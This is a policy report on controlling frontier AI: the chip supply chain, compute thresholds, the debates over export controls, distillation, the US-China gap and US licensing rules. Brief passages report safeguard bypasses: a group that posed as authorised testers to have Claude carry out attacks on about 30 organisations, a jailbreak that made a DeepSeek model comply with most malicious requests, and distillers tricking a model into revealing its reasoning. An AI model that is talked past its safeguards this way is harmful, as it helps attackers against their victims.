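# Regulation and national control of frontier AI in the United States and allied countries

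## Frontier AI, the countries that have it and the ways a state can control it

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays, a single frontier model can write software, solve mathematics problems and answer questions about chemistry or contract law. A few companies build these models. Most of the companies are American, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they have customers all over the world. Many governments therefore have to deal with a technology that their citizens and ministries use every day but that almost no country outside the United States and China can produce at the same level.

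### From chips to a working model

A model of this kind is a very large network of simple connected units. During training, the model makes predictions, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections each time a prediction is wrong, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The learned strengths are the model weights. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the units connect, together make up the working model. The weights are numbers, so whoever holds them can copy them as a file. At two bytes per number, 400 billion weights take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

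Arriving at those numbers is the expensive part. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. It takes less computing and more human labour. Finally, the developer adds filters, tools and a chat window, and decides how to release the model.

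With hosted access, the user sends a question to the developer's servers and gets back an answer, while the weights stay on those servers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released through an API, a programming interface for hosted access, making this the most common form of release.

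A trained model still needs computing power to produce each answer, a stage called inference. The newer "reasoning" models use a great deal of it because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. A hospital that uses a hosted model therefore depends on a data centre every day it is open.

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights secret, others can copy part of the model's ability by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation needs an existing "teacher" model, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can spread abilities that leading models already have.

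### Who holds each link

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Every maker of leading-edge AI chips outside China depends on them. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists Japan's Tokyo Electron among the five largest suppliers of chipmaking equipment that year, and SemiMedia put Japan's share of the 2025 equipment market at 30 per cent, second to the American share. Three Japanese firms also supply about 90 per cent of the photoresist for EUV work, the light-sensitive coating that ASML's machines need, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*.

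According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but have them made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which produces nearly all of the world's supply, mostly in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan reported that the market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. That figure covers all kinds of chips, so it understates TSMC's share of AI chip production.

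South Korea supplies most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of this market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent (figures rounded). Memory had risen to about two-thirds of the four big American designers' spending on chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and all three suppliers had effectively sold out.

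In the AI chip supply chain, the United States leads in design. By late 2025 Nvidia's chips supplied over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide. China's Huawei also designs AI chips, but American export controls limited its access to TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Most of the finished chips end up in the United States. Using customs records, Epoch AI finds that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone there and about 10 per cent to China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts the United States' share of high-performance AI computing in 2025 at around 75 per cent, China's at 14 per cent and the European Union's at less than 5 per cent. Counts of known computing clusters miss a large part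 of world capacity, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the two different methods produce much the same ranking. The Carnegie study also found no major publicly known AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea, although South Korea makes memory for data centres around the world.

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI arm. Using satellite images and permits, Epoch AI estimates that it has a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts and the computing capacity of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about four in five of the group's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

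A data centre can be in one country and its owner in another. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, some of it abroad, and most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. For example, Anthropic's work at the large site in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs on Amazon's hardware. A host government can tax, inspect and regulate a foreign-owned data centre on its soil, but this does not give it control of the models inside. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that even a locally installed model falls behind unless its provider keeps updating it.

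The models themselves are the last link in the chain. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. "Notable" is a broader class than "frontier", and a country is credited with a model if at least one author works at an institution there, so the count, if anything, overstates the smaller countries' role in frontier AI.

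Everyone in this chain depends on someone else, including the United States, but some cutoffs would take effect much faster than others. If the Dutch government stopped exports of lithography machines, chip factories would keep running the ones they have, and the shortage would build up over years. Users in Denmark would notice within a minute if an American company stopped serving them.

### The allied groups

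Four groupings come up again and again in debates about who should share in frontier AI:

- Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing arrangement between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
- AUKUS is a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, for nuclear-powered submarines and for joint work on advanced military technology, AI included.
- The G7 is a forum in which the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, with the EU attending, coordinate policy without binding one another.
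- The European Union makes binding law for its 27 member states, including rules for AI developers and a common list of goods that need an export licence.

None of the four groups includes every country that matters to the AI supply chain. South Korea and Taiwan belong to none of them, the Netherlands only to the EU, and Japan only to the G7. Apart from the United States, no member of Five Eyes or AUKUS makes EUV machines, leading-edge AI chips or high-bandwidth memory. If the US government shared models only with its intelligence partners, it would leave out the countries whose factories it needs most. A newer American initiative, Pax Silica, is built around the supply chain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it a good first step but see few signs yet of how it will work in practice.

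### Regulating developers and deciding who gets the model

A state can regulate what developers do, and it can control who has access to the models they build. People often confuse the two. Duties to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report an accident concern the developer's conduct, while a licence requirement for sending weights abroad or an order to stop serving foreign customers concerns access.

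A rule is usually a national control rather than ordinary regulation if its effect depends on the recipient's nationality or location. For example, a US developer's duty to report accidents is the same whether its customer is in Ohio or Osaka, but it could need an export licence only for the customer in Osaka.

The distinction between regulating developers and controlling foreign access matters because a state may be able to do one but not the other. The EU can fine an American developer that breaks European rules, but it cannot make that developer sell to Europeans if the US government forbids the sale. The United States could restrict foreign access to its models while requiring little of the companies that build them. An argument for regulation is also not necessarily an argument for restricting foreign access. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, that is a reason for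 safeguards against every user. It is a reason to exclude Canadians only if they are more likely than Americans to misuse the model, or harder to stop.

In practice, control of conduct and control of access get mixed. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, describes governments that want a say in when developers release frontier systems, who may use them and which abilities stay restricted, which covers both conduct and access. Some proposals mix the two on purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats domestic regulation and non-proliferation as separate institutions, but it also suggests supplying the latest chips only to those who take part in the regulatory scheme, so that access rewards good conduct. A power to delay a release is harder to classify, because it applies to the developer but also keeps the model from everyone outside the company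 while the delay lasts.

### Where a state can act

A government that wants to decide who gets frontier AI can intervene at seven points.

| Point | What a state can restrict | Why the restriction may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales of AI chips, and of the machines and parts for making them | Smuggling; rival producers |
| Remote computing | Renting time on chips in a data centre, at home or abroad | No chip crosses a border, so customs officers see nothing |
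| Weights | Sending the file abroad, or giving a foreign person access to it | One leaked copy is enough, and nobody can recall it |
| Hosted access | Which customers, in which countries, a developer may serve | Resellers, disguised locations, distillation |
| Staff | Whom a developer may hire or show controlled technology | People carry what they know to their next job |
| Publication | Release of papers, code or open weights | Free-speech law; others discover the same thing |
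| Ownership | Foreign purchases of developers, chip firms or data centres | A domestic owner may still build and hire abroad |

Chips are the most promising of these to control because they are physical objects made in very few factories. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Remote computing needs a separate rule, because buyers who cannot import chips may be able to rent them abroad. In April 2026 Epoch AI noted that American rules still generally permitted Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres outside China, subject to checks on end use and sanctions lists.

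Once a state has allowed a model's weights to leave the country, it cannot take them back, so an official in doubt will tend to refuse permission. The state can revoke hosted access at any moment, which makes that access easier to grant but less useful to an ally that wants to rely on it for its hospitals or defences.

### Measuring a model by its training compute

Any rule about frontier models needs a way to pick them out. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. For the usual kind of language model there is a simple estimate:

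training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the same as the weights. Tokens are the pieces of text on which the model trains, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

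Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is above the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold common in American rules, so the same model can be covered by the EU's rules and not by the American ones. The arithmetic is consistent with the figure for a real model of about this size, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China*.

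Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the speed of each chip by the number of chips and their running time. An H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16,000 of them would need about 65 days for the example above. A site with the capacity of Colossus 2 would need about 17 hours, and about two days to reach 10^26 operations, if its owner gave the whole site to one training run at the same efficiency. No owner is likely to do quite that, but the calculation shows roughly how far the hardware has outgrown the thresholds.

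Legislators like to base rules on training compute for practical reasons. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that officials can detect compute, measure it and restrict access to it, and that the chips come from few suppliers. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use in advance, so a threshold can trigger a review before training begins and exempt smaller projects.

But legislators care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, optimisation and architecture can raise capability without more compute. For example, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful work on its training data. Distillation weakens the link further, because the compute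 counted for the student model leaves out most of what was used to train the teacher model.

A reasoning model gets better answers by using more computing after training, at inference, to work longer on each question. None of the existing regimes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, but describes it as imperfect. The sum would also be awkward to apply, because a developer cannot know in advance how long its customers will let the model work on each question.

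A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about twenty months, and a threshold that covered only the leading models when parliament debated it will cover many less capable ones by the time the regulator is staffed. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

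Regulators also have to rely on the compute figure the developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of checking it in any of the three jurisdictions it examined. Outsiders can estimate it, but when a company discloses neither its hardware nor its model's size, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores, according to Stanford HAI. That is reasonable for research, but it would be circular as evidence in a legal dispute, because the regulator is supposed to use compute to judge how capable the model is. *Beyond Training* therefore keeps the threshold only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

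## Reasons for keeping frontier AI under domestic control, and the objections

Advocates of keeping frontier models, or the means of making them, from people abroad usually cite concerns about foreign armies, criminals, safety, jurisdiction and money. Countries that buy American models have another reason to want domestic control, because they fear losing access. These reasons support different policies, and some justify much narrower controls than their advocates ask for.

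### Rival states and criminals

The military argument is that frontier AI gives its owner a large advantage in war and espionage, that a rival government would use that advantage, and that controls can stop the rival from getting it. If all three premises are true, the state should impose the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the developer of the Claude models, makes this argument about the Chinese Communist Party. According to Anthropic, the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Its main hacking example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and chains them into attacks. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, whereas a hostile intelligence service would have kept such bugs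 for its own use.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that AI could transform armies within weeks. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that electricity took decades to do so, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI spreads at that pace, a few months' lead in models would matter little on the battlefield. Those who think a short lead matters reply that AI may speed up its own adoption. Ding allows for this but doubts that organisations can adjust so fast. He cites a team of three engineers at OpenAI who were building a product entirely with AI-written code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up that code.

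Ding's history is better evidence about armies than about hacking, because a hacking team needs no new factories or doctrine to use a better model. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, measured what a rival would gain. The testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. In a second test, with 41 flaws in a browser engine, the best models ran code of their own choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the scores are weak evidence about well-guarded targets, but the difference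 between the models is large.

The argument about criminals is that fewer people should have access to frontier models, because a model could help an amateur break into a network or make a pathogen, and safeguards sometimes fail. The US government used this reasoning when it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to withhold two models from foreign nationals. But nationality is a poor guide to who is a criminal, and criminals lie about who they are. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is backed by the Chinese state posed as a security firm doing authorised tests and used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

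Supporters of control can answer that American companies at least monitor their users, while anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, while American reference models complied with 8 per cent. This is a good reason to guard American weights and to watch every customer closely, foreign or domestic.

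### Safety, jurisdiction and money

Anthropic also makes a safety argument. When laboratories are closely matched, they feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A larger lead would relieve both pressures, so Anthropic says the United States should act to secure one. It thinks tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

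However, a lead over China would not slow the race among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and it would make AI safer only if somebody used the time for safety work, which export controls do not require. Ding cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which more competitors raise the danger at low levels of capability but can lower it at higher levels, if each team's progress is private. ChinAI adds that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, though Ding accepts that the controls may be worth it. Anthropic expects China to engage more productively with an America that is well ahead, but neither side offers much evidence.

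A simpler argument, from jurisdiction, is that a state can inspect a company's premises, question its staff and halt its work only if the company is within reach of its courts. Frontier AI may become dangerous enough to need all of this, so the state should want the developers at home. But jurisdiction is useless if the government does not exercise it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, told senators in April 2026 that Congress and the executive had little view into frontier development. She asked for disclosure of test results, of the goals that developers train their models to pursue, and of how far AI already automates AI research (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Little of this overlaps with trade secrets, so companies could disclose it without helping competitors much. The argument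 from jurisdiction supports keeping developers in the country, but it gives no reason to refuse their foreign customers.

The economic argument for protecting the technology is that frontier models are expensive to develop, and that copiers who avoid most of the cost can undercut the original developer and deprive it of the revenue it needs for its next model. Anthropic adds that democracies need a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. But a company earns nothing from customers it is barred from serving, and they may go elsewhere. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that developers have built more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Just Security concedes that downloads are not sales, and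 Anthropic says that businesses still adopt closed frontier models more readily. A threat to cut off a customer also loses bargaining power once it is carried out, because every other customer then starts looking for a second supplier.

### The argument for allies

Some allied governments want AI sovereignty, the ability to use, build and govern AI without another state being able to cut it off. As buyers of AI, they argue that they should have models under their own control because Washington can end hosted access at any time, and a sudden loss would harm hospitals, banks and armed forces. The June order made Washington's ability to end access hard to dispute, because it covered allied nationals too and lasted nearly three weeks.

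Few allies could build a frontier model, though, and an ally that trained one on Nvidia chips would still depend on American exports. The reply is that an ally needs only a tolerable fallback. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. A ministry that keeps such a model on its own computers gives up some capability, but no foreign government can switch the model off. The ministry still needs chips and staff to run it, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

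### How capability leaks

All the arguments for denying AI to rivals assume that the controls will hold. Theft of a model's weights would defeat them most completely. Toner estimates that the weights of the leading models take up several terabytes, which is awkward to smuggle out over a network but possible. The thief would get the finished model without hiring a research team, spending months on development or paying for the computing, and could then modify it.

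The thefts that Toner lists involve information used to build models. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 American prosecutors won their first economic-espionage conviction in an AI case, against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had taken confidential files, many about the company's AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories.

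Employees who change jobs can legally take knowledge with them, and a valuable training technique may be simple enough to state in one sentence. So far this movement of researchers has probably favoured the United States. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. A control that pushed foreign staff out of American laboratories would send some of that knowledge abroad.

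Rivals can also learn methods from published papers or work them out for themselves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, from limited public information within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Just knowing that a method works helps competitors decide where to focus their effort. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than those on physical goods. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, but it had moved most commercial encryption to lighter rules by 1996, once it was clear that nobody could contain published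 mathematics.

A rival will use whichever route is quickest. If officials block one, they gain only the difference between that route and the next best.

### The evidence on distillation

Distillation has become the most contested of these routes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the messages, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

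*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how such companies use the access. They have the American model write training examples, trick it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, and use it to remove errors from their data and to grade their own model's answers during training.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. The agencies dated DeepSeek's campaigns from late 2024, Moonshot's from mid-2025 and Alibaba's from late 2025, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse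 China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18 American models. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so it is not a neutral source. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, and distillation is almost certainly happening on a large scale. It is much less clear how much this helps the Chinese companies. The three agencies called it "the core" of their strategy, whereas Toner had told the Senate that it was unlikely to be even the main reason they keep up.

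CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges with Claude came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch AI puts all the worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion. Those numbers measure effort, and the benefit could still be small. To measure the benefit, an analyst would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the Chinese companies have. CNAS infers that distillation helps, because competitive firms would not otherwise bother with it. That is reasonable, but distillation was inexpensive, so even a small benefit could have justified it.

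Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a company needs severalfold, too little to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Smaller models also learn less from distillation. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8. A company that distils still has to do much of its own training, so cutting off distillation would slow the Chinese laboratories without stopping them.

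### How far behind the Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing to place DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is:

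p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates every θ and δ together from the table of right and wrong answers, then converts θ into points so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 roughly 14 times the odds, so it would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The eight-month figure is the age of GPT-5, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's model.

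DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI is an American agency and may have an interest in the answer, but its figure deserves more weight because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included private tests that no developer could have trained on.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, as Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. British and American tests a week after the release showed that its hacking ability had not caught up. A model can match its rivals at building web pages while remaining far behind at hacking, which matters more for a security control.

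Later estimates still disagree. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent in October. That figure can't be converted into months, because percentage gaps shrink whenever all the models approach the top of a test. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. Four to nine months is a reasonable working range for the gap in general ability between released models. A company that has not released its best model has a longer lead than public tests can show.

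### When a restriction pays

Export controls explain only part of the gap between American and Chinese laboratories, because American companies also have more money. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan names both limited capital and chip controls as constraints on Chinese laboratories. An assessment of the controls should therefore count only the delay they add.

In a hypothetical case, a rival would need four months to match a new American model if the US government did nothing, and six months if the government restricted the model.

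extra delay = lag with the control − lag without it = 6 − 4 = 2 months

The control has bought two months. If the government keeps the model from all foreigners until the rival catches up, however, allies go without it for the full six. Let v be the value of delaying the rival by one month and c the cost of one month's restriction. The control pays if:

2v > 6c, that is, v > 3c

For the control to be justified, a month of delay must do more than three times as much good as a month of restriction does harm. If the control had added only one month, for a lag of five, the threshold would be five times. If it had added eight, for a lag of twelve, the threshold would be one and a half times. Nobody can reliably estimate the good or the harm, but the calculation shows why a weak control that applies to everyone is the worst kind.

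The harms of control include lost sales and attacks that foreign defenders fail to prevent because they lack the best tools. Lost allied trust is harder to measure by the month, since an ally that has lost access will remember it after the control ends, so 6c is probably too low. Measures against distillation also have drawbacks. The September advisory suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

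If a control affects only the rival, c is small and even a short delay can be worthwhile. This favours restricting named buyers rather than foreigners in general. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus essay, the June order did badly on both counts because it cut off defenders everywhere while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had broadly comparable hacking ability, stayed on sale.

The value of a month's lead also depends on how people use it. A two-month lead is worth a good deal if software companies use the time to fix the flaws that a new model has found. It would be worth even more if AI begins to speed up AI research, as Anthropic expects, because a small lead could then grow by itself. If leads do not compound and nobody uses the time, a two-month lead only delays the rival by two months.

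### Substitutes abroad and concentration at home

Controls can also shorten a rival's lag in the long run, because they give it a reason to build what it can no longer buy. Ding warns that chip controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead suppliers to rearrange their trade so that future controls can't reach it. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips for years before the controls began, and that the results remain poor. It cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei's output of computing power, already tiny beside Nvidia's, will fall to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027.

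The disagreement is largely about time. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is far less sure beyond that. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2028 can accept controls that lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035. Ding expects the effects to take a decade or more, which would make the same trade-off look bad. The objection is stronger for models than for chips because substitutes already exist. A foreign company that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same day.

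Even a control that worked perfectly would leave the most capable AI with one government and a few companies under its law. Anthropic itself gives a reason to worry about this, which is that authoritarian rule has always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and powerful AI may remove that need. The same reasoning applies to any government, not only China's. Anthropic answers that elected governments should bear the responsibility, and elections and courts do restrain them. But those restraints work partly because officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and AI would weaken that protection.

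Ding calls the choice between American leadership and authoritarian rule a false one, and doubts that repression would become entrenched around the world if China kept pace. Even if Ding is only partly right, the danger grows as fewer governments have the technology. Anthropic writes of a lead for "democracies", but a control that also shuts out Britain, Japan and the Netherlands gives the lead to the United States alone.

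## Export licences for chips, remote computing and model weights

The export licence is the US government's main legal tool for supplying a technology to some countries while keeping it from others. Its permanent legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*. The Act covers "dual-use" goods, civilian goods that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. BIS can change them without consulting the public first, which helps explain why the rules for AI chips have changed so often.

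### How the licence system works

An exporter has to work out whether American law covers the item, what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

American export law still applies to goods after they leave the country. If a German company resells an American server to a buyer in Brazil, the sale is a "re-export" and may need an American licence. The law also covers many goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, whose text appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a foreign-made chip can need a licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it relies on equipment derived from them. Nearly every factory that makes leading-edge chips relies on such equipment, so an AI chip made in Taiwan for a Japanese customer normally falls under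 American law.

The exporter then looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology, as BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* sets out. Each entry has a five-character control number. AI chips are in 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for physical goods. Computers that contain such chips are in 4A090. The letter D stands for software and E for technology, meaning the know-how needed to make or use something. Goods that are not on the list seldom need a licence.

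BIS defines AI chips mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

BIS sorts destination countries into overlapping groups. Group A:5 contains close partners, which can receive many sensitive goods with less paperwork. Each D group contains countries that raise a particular concern, such as missiles in D:4. Group D:5 is for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most of the AI rules add Macau by name. When an export needs a licence, BIS presumes approval for some applications, decides others case by case, and presumes refusal for the most sensitive. Licence exceptions let an exporter skip the application if it meets set conditions.

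A sale to a harmless destination can still need a licence because of the buyer or the intended use. These end-use controls usually apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of that buyer or use. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter cannot protect itself by failing to ask. BIS can also send an individual company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a named item or transaction.

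Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled source code or technology to a foreign person who is in the United States at the time. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any body not incorporated in the country. According to the text on CustomsMobile, BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to a Chinese-born engineer who has since become a Canadian citizen is therefore an export to Canada. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, so a foreign employee may be free to use a program whose source code they are not allowed to read.

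### From chips for China to chips for everyone

BIS first applied this system to AI chips on a large scale on 7 October 2022, with controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment aimed at China. It tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China needed a licence for these chips wherever they received them, as Mondaq reports. Without this rule, a Chinese company could have taken delivery through a subsidiary in, say, Dubai. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and extended its controls to more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

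In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and put model weights on the control list for the first time. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes three tiers of countries.

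| Tier | Members | AI chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States and 18 allies | No individual licence for companies based in the tier, on conditions | No individual licence for companies based in the tier, if they store the weights securely |
| 2 | All other countries | Approval likely until the country uses up its quota, then refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| 3 | Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal |

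The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The list included every member of Five Eyes, AUKUS and the G7, and the main countries in the chip supply chain. But it left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, including NATO allies such as Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Those 17 were in tier 2, as were Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland.

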